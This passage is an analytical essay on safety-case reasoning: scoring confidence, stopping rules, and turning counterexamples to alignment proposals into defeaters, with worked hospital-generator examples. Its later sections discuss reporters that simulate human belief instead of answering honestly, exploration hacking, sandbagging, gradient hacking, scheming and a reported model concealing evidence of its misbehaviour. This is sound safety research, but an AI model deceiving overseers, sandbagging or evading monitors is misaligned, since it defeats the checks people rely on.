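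An attacker's motivation is also hard to account for. The methodology lists it as a component of attack potential but gives it no points, because the probability of an attack is hard to derive from it. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating how much time people would spend on an attack. An AI agent doesn't get bored or need to earn a living, so there is no obvious way to make the same estimate for it.

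A cautious evaluator could give no points for time or expertise and count only the obstacles that the hospital controls. The example attack would then score 7 points (Basic), with 3 because the agent must not see the design document and 4 because the attack needs several days of access. The 4 points count only if the hospital limits the agent's access. To reach 25 points this way, an attack would have to need something like critical information (11), at least a month of access (10) and specialised equipment (4), none of which the agent could get. The bands were designed for human attackers, so even a score of 25 would not mean the same thing for a model.

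The "none" setting looks more useful than the points. If monitoring would reliably stop the agent before it could finish, the attack is impossible however skilled the agent is, just as patrols stop an intruder who needs two weeks in the building. The safety case would then depend on the claim that the monitors catch such attacks in time. The hospital can test that claim by having people, or other models, attempt attacks under the same monitoring. It would have to refute the defeater that the agent can act in a way the monitors don't recognise as an attack.

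## Judging how much confidence remains and when to stop

Even a careful team ends up with a mixture of refuted defeaters, accepted risks and open questions. Someone then has to decide whether the system is fit to use and whether to keep looking for doubts. Researchers have proposed several methods for weighing this mixture, which can lead to very different judgements about the same case.

### Counting the doubts that are gone

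Goodenough and colleagues write confidence as i|n, where a team has eliminated i of the n doubts it has identified. They took the notation from L. Jonathan Cohen, who called it a Baconian probability. They count only the doubts nearest the ends of the branches, because these more specific doubts have replaced the broader ones. In the keypad case, the team has eliminated four of the six doubts about the markings, so confidence that the markings are unambiguous is 4|6. The score can't be reduced like a fraction, since 2|4 leaves two doubts open and 1|2 leaves only one.

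This way of scoring is awkward because confidence can appear to fall as engineers come to understand their evidence better. In the example of the program with four blocks of code, one successful test removes three of the four rebutting defeaters, for a score of 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues then look at the test itself and at the inference from it. They remove one undercutting defeater but leave three undermining ones open, such as the possibility that the results come from an old version of the system. The score is now 4|8, and anyone who reads the scores as percentages will think that confidence has fallen from 75% to 50%.

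The same thing would happen at the hospital. Suppose its engineers have removed eight of ten doubts about the generators, and a reviewer then notices that both generators share a fuel tank. The score drops from 8|10 to 8|11, but it would have stayed at 8|10 if nobody had noticed the tank.

Goodenough and colleagues answer that the denominator is "not so interesting". They look instead at the doubts that remain and ask whether each deserves more work. Their program has only two paths, so an author who argued path by path would score 1|2 after the same test, but one rebutting defeater would remain either way. Looking at the remaining doubts also deals well with padding. If the hospital added thirty easy doubts and refuted them all, its score would rise from 8|10 to 38|40, but it would still have two open doubts.

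It doesn't fully deal with new discoveries, because noticing the tank also raises the number of open doubts from two to three. Confidence probably should fall, because the generators shared a tank all along and the earlier score was too generous. The score reflects the doubts people have listed, and that list may be short only because nobody looked very hard.

Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, points out that Cohen's i|n was a rank, not a count. Cohen put the tests for a type of hypothesis in order, starting with the circumstances most likely to prove it false. Each test repeated all the earlier ones and added something new. For example, to test whether bees can tell colours apart, a scientist might vary the shape of the food source, then both its shape and its smell. A hypothesis at 4|n has better support than one at 3|n in the same series,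 but Cohen did not think anyone could say how much better.

Doubts in an eliminative argument have no such order. A score of 1|2 could mean that the team has dealt with the shared tank and left a faded label, or the reverse. Goodenough and colleagues reply, in a passage that Graydon quotes, that a developer would leave low-impact doubts out of the case. That would exclude the label, but some serious doubts are still much more serious than others. Graydon recommends renaming the count and telling regulators and developers that it still needs careful study.

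Goodenough and colleagues don't treat the count of eliminated doubts as the probability that a claim is true. If each of a program's four blocks of code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gross error, the program has a 99.6% chance of having none before testing and about a 99.9% chance after the single test. They find the change from 0|4 to 3|4 more informative because it shows why the test helped. The count does show this, but someone deciding whether to run the program would also want to know the 99.6% figure. Goodenough and colleagues suggest putting any such probability inside the claim, as in "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then counting the doubts about that claim.

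### Doubts that could change the decision

Bloomfield and Rushby use a different test in Assurance 2.0. A team can stop when it is confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision" to use the system. Under this test, the faded label doesn't matter, but the shared tank blocks the case however many other doubts the team has refuted. Bloomfield and Rushby attach probabilities to the argument only after checking that it is logically sound. They use the probabilities mainly for less critical systems, where a team may accept less confidence to save effort, and for assessing residual doubts.

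Their cautious way of combining the probabilities is called the sum of doubts. An argument step can fail only if at least one of its subclaims S₁ to Sₙ, or its sideclaim W, is false. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so

P(C) ≥ 1 − [P(not W) + P(not S₁) + … + P(not Sₙ)]

Suppose the hospital's safety argument has four subclaims: the generators start, they carry the load, they have enough fuel, and the transfer switch works. The engineers are 99% sure of each, and 98% sure of the sideclaim that nothing else matters. The total doubt is 4 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.06, so confidence in the top claim is at least 0.94.

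The alternative is to multiply the five probabilities, which gives 0.941, but this assumes that the claims are independent. The main attraction of summing the doubts is that it gives a valid lower limit however the claims are related. If a single cause, such as a flood, lay behind all the doubts, the chance that all five claims hold could be as high as 0.98. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, incorrectly say that both methods assume independence.

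Neither method works well for a large case. With a hundred claims at 99% each, the sum of doubts gives no confidence and the product gives 37%. A more thorough argument also tends to score worse, because every extra claim with any uncertainty lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby let a team adjust the figures by hand to make up for this, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make two assessments hard to compare. Barrett and colleagues also report that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute figures. The figures are for comparing versions of an argument or finding the part that most needs work.

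### Bayesian networks and NASA's counterexamples

In a Bayesian belief network, an analyst states how likely each part of an argument is to hold given the parts it depends on, and software works out the rest. This makes it possible to allow for shared causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hospital's fuel is dirty, and that in a long blackout a generator fails with probability 0.5 on dirty fuel and 0.01 on clean fuel. Each generator then has a 5.9% chance of failing. Someone who treated the two as independent would put the chance of losing both at about 0.35%. A network that includes the shared tank gives

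0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 2.5%

which is about seven times as high. The price is that the analyst has to supply more numbers, and it is often unclear where they should come from.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Holloway at NASA (2016), examined twelve ways of calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used methods that separate disbelief in a claim from lack of knowledge about it. The proponents of only two had gathered any evidence that their technique worked. In one study, 31 master's students assessed short arguments, and the technique's answers differed from theirs by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they assessed the same argument twice. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but the study's researchers had used the same experiment to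 set the technique's parameters. In the other study, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, and 13 agreed that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments. This measured the experts' opinion of the technique, not its accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway then altered the proponents' own examples and found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. They could not test the other three this way, because the proponents had given no example that anyone could replicate or suitably alter. Some techniques hid missing or contrary evidence. For example, suppose the hospital lists 21 hazards and averages its confidence that it has controlled each one. It is 99% confident about twenty of them and has no confidence about the last, because a test showed that the transfer switch doesn't work. The average is 94%, the same as for the sound argument above. Other results depended on how broadly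 the author happened to define the hazards.

A counterexample shows that a technique can go wrong, but not that it is worse than an expert's unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still do better on average than the alternatives. They say that it would take controlled experiments or historical studies to show this, and that until such evidence exists, nobody should recommend these techniques as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

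According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to escape the criticism because they calculate probabilities only for arguments they have already judged sound, and do so conservatively. This answers the broken switch example well, since an open or sustained defeater would prevent the calculation, and the sum of doubts would give zero anyway. It doesn't provide the requested evidence that the figures predict anything.

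Practitioners also seem unconvinced by quantified confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and one positively. The one who was positive had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions about the probabilities. BlackBerry QNX, which replaced its own Bayesian networks with the eliminative method in 2018, concedes that the newer approach is "still not quantitative" but thinks that it makes a case more honest.

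### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument, using a published template for the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They expanded only a small part of the argument, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim rests on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within a day, the developer revises its safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more day. The calculation uses seven probabilities, including those for the evidence and the sideclaims. With made-up values between 0.6 and 0.9, the product method gave a confidence of 0.17 and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero. For either method to give 95%, all seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%.

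They doubt that anyone could justify figures that high, particularly for predictions about how people will behave. This fragment is also only part of a much larger case, and 95% may be too low for a serious harm. They note that an argument with several different lines of support for the same claim might do better, but they leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require. They think producing the numbers is useful mainly because the work improves the case.

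To estimate the probabilities of the defeaters, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts and assigned them 40 roles, such as futurist and economist. The panel stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to experts whose answers changed little between rounds.

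Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, because a forecaster who gives every question the same probability is perfectly calibrated if that probability matches the overall rate. This is a real concern here because the panel's forecasts were less extreme than the humans'.

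They then asked it about eight defeaters from the template:

| Defeater | Estimated probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have a disincentive to shut systems down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% |
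| There is limited visibility of enhancements to the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get past fine-tuning | 19% |

Across ten runs the figures varied by only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour. But repeated answers from the same model will agree whether or not they are right. Seven of the panel's eight figures lie within 11 points of one another, so they barely distinguish between the doubts. The meaning of the 71% given to "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" is also unclear, since it is almost certain that they *may*. The figure for scheming deserves the least trust, because the model's knowledge ended in October 2023, long before METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to conceal evidence of its own misbehaviour.

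### Which defeater to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues also propose an order of work. A team should first take any defeater that challenges a step of reasoning, then any that would force wide changes to the system or the argument if it turned out to be true. It ranks the rest by a score:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Here probability is the chance that the team will sustain the defeater, impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted it, and effort is a rough estimate between 0 and 1. The team chooses the weights. In their example, the first defeater is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and the second is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With all weights set to 1:

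| | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go undetected | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers don't shut the system down | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

So the team would look into detection first. Prioritizing doubts is sensible, because finding a fatal problem early saves work on everything else. Adding probability to impact is harder to defend. If two doubts take the same effort to investigate, one that is 90% likely but would barely matter (impact 0.01) outranks one that is 20% likely and affects half the confidence in the case (impact 0.5). Multiplying the two numbers would reverse the order. Barrett and colleagues note that the impact values in their example are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and advise teams to check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

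### If the right doubt isn't on the list

Elimination works only if the list of possibilities includes the true one. A detective who clears nine of ten suspects has found the thief only if the thief was one of the ten. This is the main objection to the approach, and Goodenough and colleagues don't deny it. They say that most people new to the idea find it disturbing that somebody can always add another doubt. They reply that every safety case is open to revision when there is new information, and that their method only makes this explicit.

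Calculating a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because a doubt that nobody has thought of is missing from a Bayesian network just as it is from n. The sum of doubts at least includes a term for it. In the hospital's calculation, the objection falls under the 0.98, the engineers' confidence that nothing else matters. If a reviewer thinks 0.70 is more realistic, the result drops from 0.94 to 0.66. Even if the four subclaims were certain, the result would be only 0.70. More tests of the generators wouldn't remove the remaining doubt, which is whether the engineers have listed everything.

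The objection therefore matters less when people understand the kind of system well. Diesel generators have been failing for over a century, and the usual causes are well known. A list of those causes probably covers most of the risk, so working through it is valuable even though it is incomplete. A new kind of AI model has no comparable record of failures, so a similar list would justify less confidence.

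Barrett and colleagues face this problem with new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model for unimagined attacks, so the template relies on monitoring after release, which may also miss them. If the team accepts that possibility as a residual doubt, it has to estimate the risk, which it can't do well for an attack it can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm from unexpected sources. That seems a better use of effort than adding more speculative doubts, though somebody would have to show that the resilience was enough.

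The objection also bears on a question that Barrett and colleagues leave open, whether refuting a defeater should only restore confidence to its level before anyone thought of the defeater or raise it further. The answer depends on what the earlier confidence allowed for. If the engineers' 0.98 already reflected the chance that such doubts would come up, refuting one more should change little. But if a capable new reviewer searches hard and every doubt she raises turns out to be false, the engineers have a reason to raise the figure.

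### When to stop looking

One possible rule is to stop when new doubts become rare. Suppose three review sessions of equal length produce 12, 6 and 3 new doubts. If the number keeps halving, later sessions will find about three more in total. This assumes that the reviewers are still trying as hard as at the start, and that the doubts they haven't found are like those they have. The second assumption can fail, as it did at QNX, where a new question exposed problems that six earlier rounds had missed. A falling rate may show only that these reviewers, using this method, have found most of what they can. It is stronger evidence that few doubts remain if the team has recently changed its reviewers or its method.

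A second rule applies the fish-counting formula that Bloomfield tried on language models to two teams that don't talk to each other. If one team finds 20 doubts and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The hospital could decide in advance to stop when, for instance, the estimate of missing doubts is below two.

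As with the language models, the estimate is too low if the teams think alike and too high if they specialise in different things. It also assumes that every doubt is about equally easy to find, and that somebody can tell when two differently worded doubts are the same. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers found 45 fallacies, 8 of them in common. If each reviewer found about the same number, the formula gives a total of around 88. That is probably too high, since one of them didn't mark every instance, but it suggests that many fallacies were still unfound. The formula also counts a faded label and a shared fuel tank as one doubt each, so a low estimate of missing doubts doesn't rule out a serious one.

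The simplest rule for when to stop is a fixed budget, such as 200 hours of review. It assumes that whoever set the budget knew how much searching the system needed. In some industries a standard sets the amount, requiring more work for more dangerous systems, but Barrett and colleagues point out that developers of the most advanced AI have no such standard and must decide for themselves. A budget set before the work starts has one advantage over the other rules, which is that a team that wants to finish can't stop early by deciding that it has run out of new doubts, but it doesn't show what the team has missed.

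Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion fits the purpose best because it concerns the decision itself. But it relies on people's judgement of which doubts are credible, and a developer with a launch date may judge fewer doubts credible than an outsider would. Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to finish with a "sentencing statement", which sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided. In Barrett and colleagues' version, evaluators also state what evidence could prove them wrong. The statement makes it harder to dismiss a doubt, because the evaluator has to put her name to her reasons.

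A team could use the budget as a minimum, bring in a second team before relying on a falling rate, and apply Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion to whatever is left. It should decide whether the system is safe to use separately from when to stop searching. If the 200 hours run out while the hospital still doesn't know whether sediment will clog both generators, it should delay opening the new ward or arrange another source of power.

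## Turning counterexamples to alignment proposals into defeaters

Alignment researchers often have to judge a training method for AI systems that nobody has built yet. They can't test the method the way engineers can run the hospital's generators before anyone depends on them, so they attack it on paper. They call a successful attack a counterexample, and an assurance team would call it a defeater, though the two communities don't always agree on what counts as a successful attack.

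### Proposing a method and breaking it

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center describes how he looks for training methods that might produce a trustworthy AI system. After thinking of a method, he tries to tell a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, for instance because the system strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he changes the method or starts again with a new one. If he doesn't, he fills in more details of the method, which makes it easier to attack. He also rejects methods that would make a system uncompetitive, since developers would be tempted to use something else.

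He counts a story as plausible if it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. Some stories fail this test once he works out the details. In one, an AI system predicted events by simulating individual atoms, which he realised was impossible because the system would have to simulate the computer it was running on. But the underlying problem remained in a more realistic story, in which the system heuristically models some of the world at a lower level than people do.

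### A reporter that says what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, apply the routine to an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI model, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system chooses actions that should lead to a highly rated one. But some of the best-looking videos could come from tampering. If a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the camera still shows what looks like a diamond. The predictor could hardly forecast this picture without somehow representing the swap, so it contains information that the people rating the video can't see.

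The builder proposes to extract this information by adding a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can't label videos of plans too complicated to follow, so the builder trains the reporter on simple cases, where people are confident of the right answer, and hopes that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

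The breaker responds with a test case. Suppose the predictor and the people both model the world with Bayesian networks but use different variables. The predictor might track what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The builder wants a direct translator, a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the person's. But training could instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe from the actions and the video alone and gives that as its answer. Both reporters answer the training questions correctly, because people understand those cases. When a cleverer plan fools the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, whereas the direct translator would answer that it is gone.

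To win the round, the breaker must argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it had the information to answer correctly. The builder can reply that the scenario is implausible, but has no good reply in this round because it isn't obvious which of the two reporters would result from gradient descent, the usual training procedure.

### Where the counterexample attaches

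Christiano and his colleagues don't present their proposal as an assurance case. It could be written like this:

- Top claim: the reporter answers every question honestly, including questions about plans that people can't follow.
- Evidence: the reporter's answers to the training questions match the labels that people gave.
- Premise: those labels are correct.
- Inference rule: a reporter that answers the training questions correctly will answer all questions honestly.

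The human simulator is an undercutting defeater of the inference rule, because the evidence and the premise could both be true and the top claim still false. It isn't a rebutting defeater, since the breaker hasn't trained a reporter and caught it giving a false answer. A mislabelled video would be an undermining defeater, and a serious one. The human simulator would copy the labeller's mistake, so it would score better in training than the honest reporter. (The layout and the three classifications are an interpretation, since Christiano and his colleagues use neither.)

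The wording of the defeater matters. The thought experiment establishes, for the test case, that "a human simulator would have passed the same training", but it can't establish the stronger prediction that "training will produce a human simulator". The weaker statement is enough to undercut the inference. In Good's formula, a perfect training score has probability 1 with either reporter, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the weight of evidence is zero. More training questions of the same kind would not help distinguish the two reporters.

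### One revision and the next counterexample

In the first revision, the builder changes who labels the videos. A trusted person operates the security system, deliberately tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the video with what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer now gets this training question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

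The breaker's next counterexample is a more diligent simulator, which checks for all 100 weaknesses and so catches number 9. Doing this perfectly would take too much computation, so the breaker proposes a reporter that does the best it can. In training, it makes mistakes only when the operator has also fooled the predictor, and the direct translator is wrong in those cases too. Later, the AI system might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The diligent simulator would miss this because it looks only for things that people understand.

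| | First proposal | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels the videos | People who watch them | The person who planned the tampering |
| Inference rule | A reporter that is right about simple cases is honest about all cases | A reporter that is right even when observers are fooled is honest about all cases |
| Undercutting defeater | Unless it reports what an observer would believe | Unless it reports what a person would conclude after the most thorough check possible |

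The revision refutes the first defeater, but the second challenges the same inference. Both are versions of a more general doubt, "unless a dishonest reporter could have given the same answers in training". Christiano and his colleagues try two more ways of improving the training data and find a counterexample to each. They conclude that better data is not enough and that training must favour the honest reporter in some other way, such as by penalising reporters that do a lot of computation.

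### Doubts about a safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, start much closer to an assurance case, since they write out claims and defeaters in CAE notation. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research, and sketch an argument that the model won't sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The model runs for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and produces something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

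The developers train the model by having two AI debaters argue about the answer to a question and rewarding them according to a judge's verdict. An argument might have too many branches for anyone to check, so the debaters pursue a single line through it and the judge rules only on the last point. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, though it follows only one of a vast number of possible sequences.

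Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the model is in use.
4. With so few errors, the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

They see two especially important obstacles, obfuscated arguments and exploration hacking. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available, so a dishonest debater might use one to avoid losing. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, so that people don't learn about it.

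The classifications below are an interpretation, because Buhl and colleagues do not sort their doubts into the three kinds of defeater. The last column gives the status as of May 2025.

| Doubt | What it attacks | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | The claim that a debate gives nearly the same answers as checking every possible argument | Rebutting | Open, though a forthcoming debate format might avoid them |
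| Exploration hacking | The step from "scores have stopped improving" to "the debaters are close to their best play" | Undercutting | Open, with no robust way to rule it out |
| The model manipulates its own training (gradient hacking) | The same step | Undercutting | Set aside on the assumption that the model isn't capable of it |
| A debater wins with a false claim by using a word in two senses | The claim that checking every argument would find the truth | Rebutting | Open, and the forthcoming format doesn't prevent it |
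| Human judges have biases that nobody has noticed | The judgements that decide the rewards | Undermining | Open |
| Judges are accurate in mathematics but not in other fields | The step from trial debates in mathematics to research questions | Undercutting | Open |
| The model learns more harmful actions while in use | The earlier estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Undermining | Open |

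Some of these labels depend on where the reviewer attaches the doubt. Obfuscated arguments rebut the claim about checking every argument, but they undercut the larger inference from good debating to correct answers, because the answer could be wrong even if both debaters argued as well as possible.

Another open problem may affect the system's usefulness rather than its safety. The forthcoming format works only for questions whose answers are stable, meaning that small changes in the intermediate probabilities don't alter the result. If a question is unstable, the system returns no answer. Too many unstable questions would make the system useless but not dangerous, so this doubt belongs under a separate claim about usefulness.

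Laying out the steps also makes it easier to notice further doubts. For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues propose calculating how many bad actions to expect in one run and comparing this with the number needed for sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and that sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The model would then be expected to take one bad action per run, which looks safe. But a model that made no errors in 19 runs and 20 errors in the next would have the same average. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that errors could add up across runs, but not that they could be concentrated in a single run. Retraining the model partway through a run might prevent this, but the average error rate doesn't rule it out.

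### Reusing objections and keeping partial answers

Naming the step that an objection attacks makes the objection easier to reuse. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups the proposals submitted for the reporter problem by strategy. A counterexample already on the center's list applied to one group, and the best proposals in that group received only an honourable mention. With a record of defeaters, people could check their proposals against known counterexamples before submitting them.

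An old objection can also apply to a new kind of argument. Christiano and his colleagues wrote in 2021 that debate would not solve the reporter problem even if every other difficulty with it disappeared. One reason is that, although AI assistants could help people understand more of what the predictor has learned, teaching people all of it might take far more computation than training the predictor did. In the safety case sketch, this objection would attack the claim that checking every argument would find the truth. Buhl and colleagues mention a similar doubt, that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, but they treat it mainly as a limit on which questions the system can answer. The earlier work suggests that it could also affect safety. If an experiment is misleading in a way that only the model can detect, and no argument that people could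 follow would reveal this, the false answer "the experiment is sound" might win the debate.

Because the game ends in a win or a loss, it can obscure the partial progress made by a failed proposal, such as the penalty on computation. A human simulator has to work out what a person would believe for each question, while a direct translator may be able to reuse work the predictor has already done, so the penalty could favour the direct translator. The breaker replies that the training questions may be too easy for this saving to matter. Christiano and his colleagues find this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones, because they can't rule out a set of training questions hard enough to give the direct translator the advantage. A defeater record could list the doubt as unresolved, along with what would refute it.

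Similarly, Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box blank for two claims. One, which they call "mostly a hunch", is that exploration hacking is the main reason training might settle on the wrong strategy. The other is that the answers are stable. In eliminative argumentation, both branches would end in "undeveloped", so nobody could mistake them for accepted risks.

Translating a counterexample into a defeater can also narrow it. A breaker usually tries to defeat a whole category of proposals at once, whereas a defeater applies to one point in one argument and encourages a local repair, such as the first revision of the reporter. If the team had recorded only "unless it reports what an observer would believe", it could have marked the doubt as refuted and moved on. The general version of a doubt is therefore worth attaching as well as the specific one.

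### Conceivable failures and credible ones

A breaker, who looks for counterexamples to an alignment proposal, doesn't need to show that a scenario is likely. Christiano and his colleagues hold that a training strategy must not fail in their Bayesian test case "regardless of how likely that is", because the case is consistent and physically possible. Assurance reviewers ask for more than possibility. Bloomfield and Rushby's test, for instance, covers only credible doubts that could change the decision.

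Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise existing safety cases for advanced AI from a safety engineering perspective. They want developers to eliminate a hazard if they can, reduce its likelihood or severity if they can't, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. One of their examples is a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A breaker would say the method failed because some scheming remains, but Feakins and colleagues treat it as a reduction in risk, and the developer may decide to accept the risk that is left.

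There are good reasons for the breaker's standard. Christiano and his colleagues fear that a method that works for human-level AI systems could fail soon after the systems surpass people, with little warning and too little time to find another. Experience with today's models would then be a poor guide, and any probability estimate would be largely a guess. The diamond's security system also searches many plans for one that looks good, so it might find the rare plan that fools the camera, just as an attacker might find the one unguarded way into the hospital's records. The standard is practical for research as well, because thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than measuring how it behaves.

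But hardly any real system could pass. A meteorite could destroy both of the hospital's generators, but nobody would keep the ward closed for that reason. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If nobody finds one, people will still have to choose between imperfect systems, and a list of conceivable failures with no likelihoods wouldn't help them much. He expects that even a method that survived the game would need a lot of practical work before anyone felt confident in it.

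The risk-based standard is hard to apply when the harm is extreme. Feakins and colleagues note that if there were even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, so a far-fetched scenario would count for as much as a likely one. They think that the British principle of reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable eases the problem, because it lets a developer stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. But if the harm were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate and the developer could never stop, so the principle helps only if someone first gives the harm a finite value. Someone also has to decide how small a chance of catastrophe is tolerable, because the principle doesn't specify it.

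The same case can use both standards. Any conceivable doubt can go on the list, and a team that accepts a far-fetched counterexample as a residual doubt has to explain why. Barrett and colleagues want a quick way to investigate threats that people identify after a system is in use, which could include newly published counterexamples. If there is no evidence either way, leaving the doubt open would be more accurate than calling it not credible.

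Buhl and colleagues already combine the standards. They assume that every error has the worst possible effect, since nobody can tell which errors the judges will miss, but they set gradient hacking aside because their hypothetical model is only slightly superhuman. Assuming the worst seems right where there is no evidence. Setting gradient hacking aside depends on an assumption about what the model can do, and a developer with a real model would need to support that assumption with tests that the model couldn't deliberately fail.

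Judging whether the human simulator is a credible defeater would take experiments. A team could train reporters on small models in settings where the team knows the truth but the people who label the data can be fooled, and then count how often training produces a simulator. If this happened in 40 of 100 attempts, the defeater would clearly be credible. If it never happened in 100 attempts, the 3/n rule would put the rate below about 3% for models like those. The team would still need an argument that training a far more capable model would give the same result.

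## Writing a frontier AI safety case that lists its own defeaters

A developer that has trained a model can test it, so its argument doesn't have to rest on thought experiments. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue that companies building the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case is one way to do this. "Safe enough" means the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so the claim stays vague until someone specifies how much risk is acceptable and who will use the system. A model that only the company's staff can use raises different doubts from one that anybody can download.

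The developer can argue for the claim in several ways. It can say that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards (an inability argument), that the safeguards would stop the model from causing the harm (a control argument), or that the model could cause the harm but consistently behaves well (a trustworthiness argument). In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose inability for their detailed template because it is the simplest and best understood of these arguments. They note that developers at the time largely relied on it, explicitly or implicitly.

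### From a claim about cyber risk to a test score

The template supports the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, so the developer deals with each kind separately.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
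3. The developer turns each scenario into tasks that it can test. The example uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in the target system.
4. It measures how well people at different skill levels do on the tasks without the model. The model fails the safety test if it could raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.
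5. It runs the tasks in several ways, for instance with the model working alone, with an evaluator giving hints, or with people using the model as an assistant.
6. It argues that the tests brought out everything the model can do. This means that the evaluators tried hard enough and that the model didn't sandbag.

The developer can't test for novel attacks, so it promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary.

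Goemans and colleagues advise testing at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This inference works fairly well for people, since someone who can't pick a simple lock probably can't open a bank vault. It is weaker for AI models, which can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at ones people find hard. A model might be too unreliable to guide a beginner through a whole attack but still save an expert weeks on one difficult step. The template doesn't list this undercutting defeater.

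### The doubts the template does list

The template includes eight defeaters. Goemans and colleagues attach each one to a particular part of the argument and suggest answers to most. Barrett, Fox and colleagues later used a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities of the same eight defeaters.

| Doubt | What it attacks | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| A novel attack could do harm before anyone notices and responds | The monitoring of novel attacks | None in the template |
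| Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down | The promise to respond | None in the template |
| Some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security | The list of scenarios | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly on | The choice of tasks | Outside validation, or a common standard for tasks |
| Combined scores may miss abilities that are dangerous together | The choice of tasks and thresholds | Outside validation, or a common standard for tasks |
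| Others may improve the model in ways they don't disclose | The claim that evaluators tried hard enough | Conservative thresholds |
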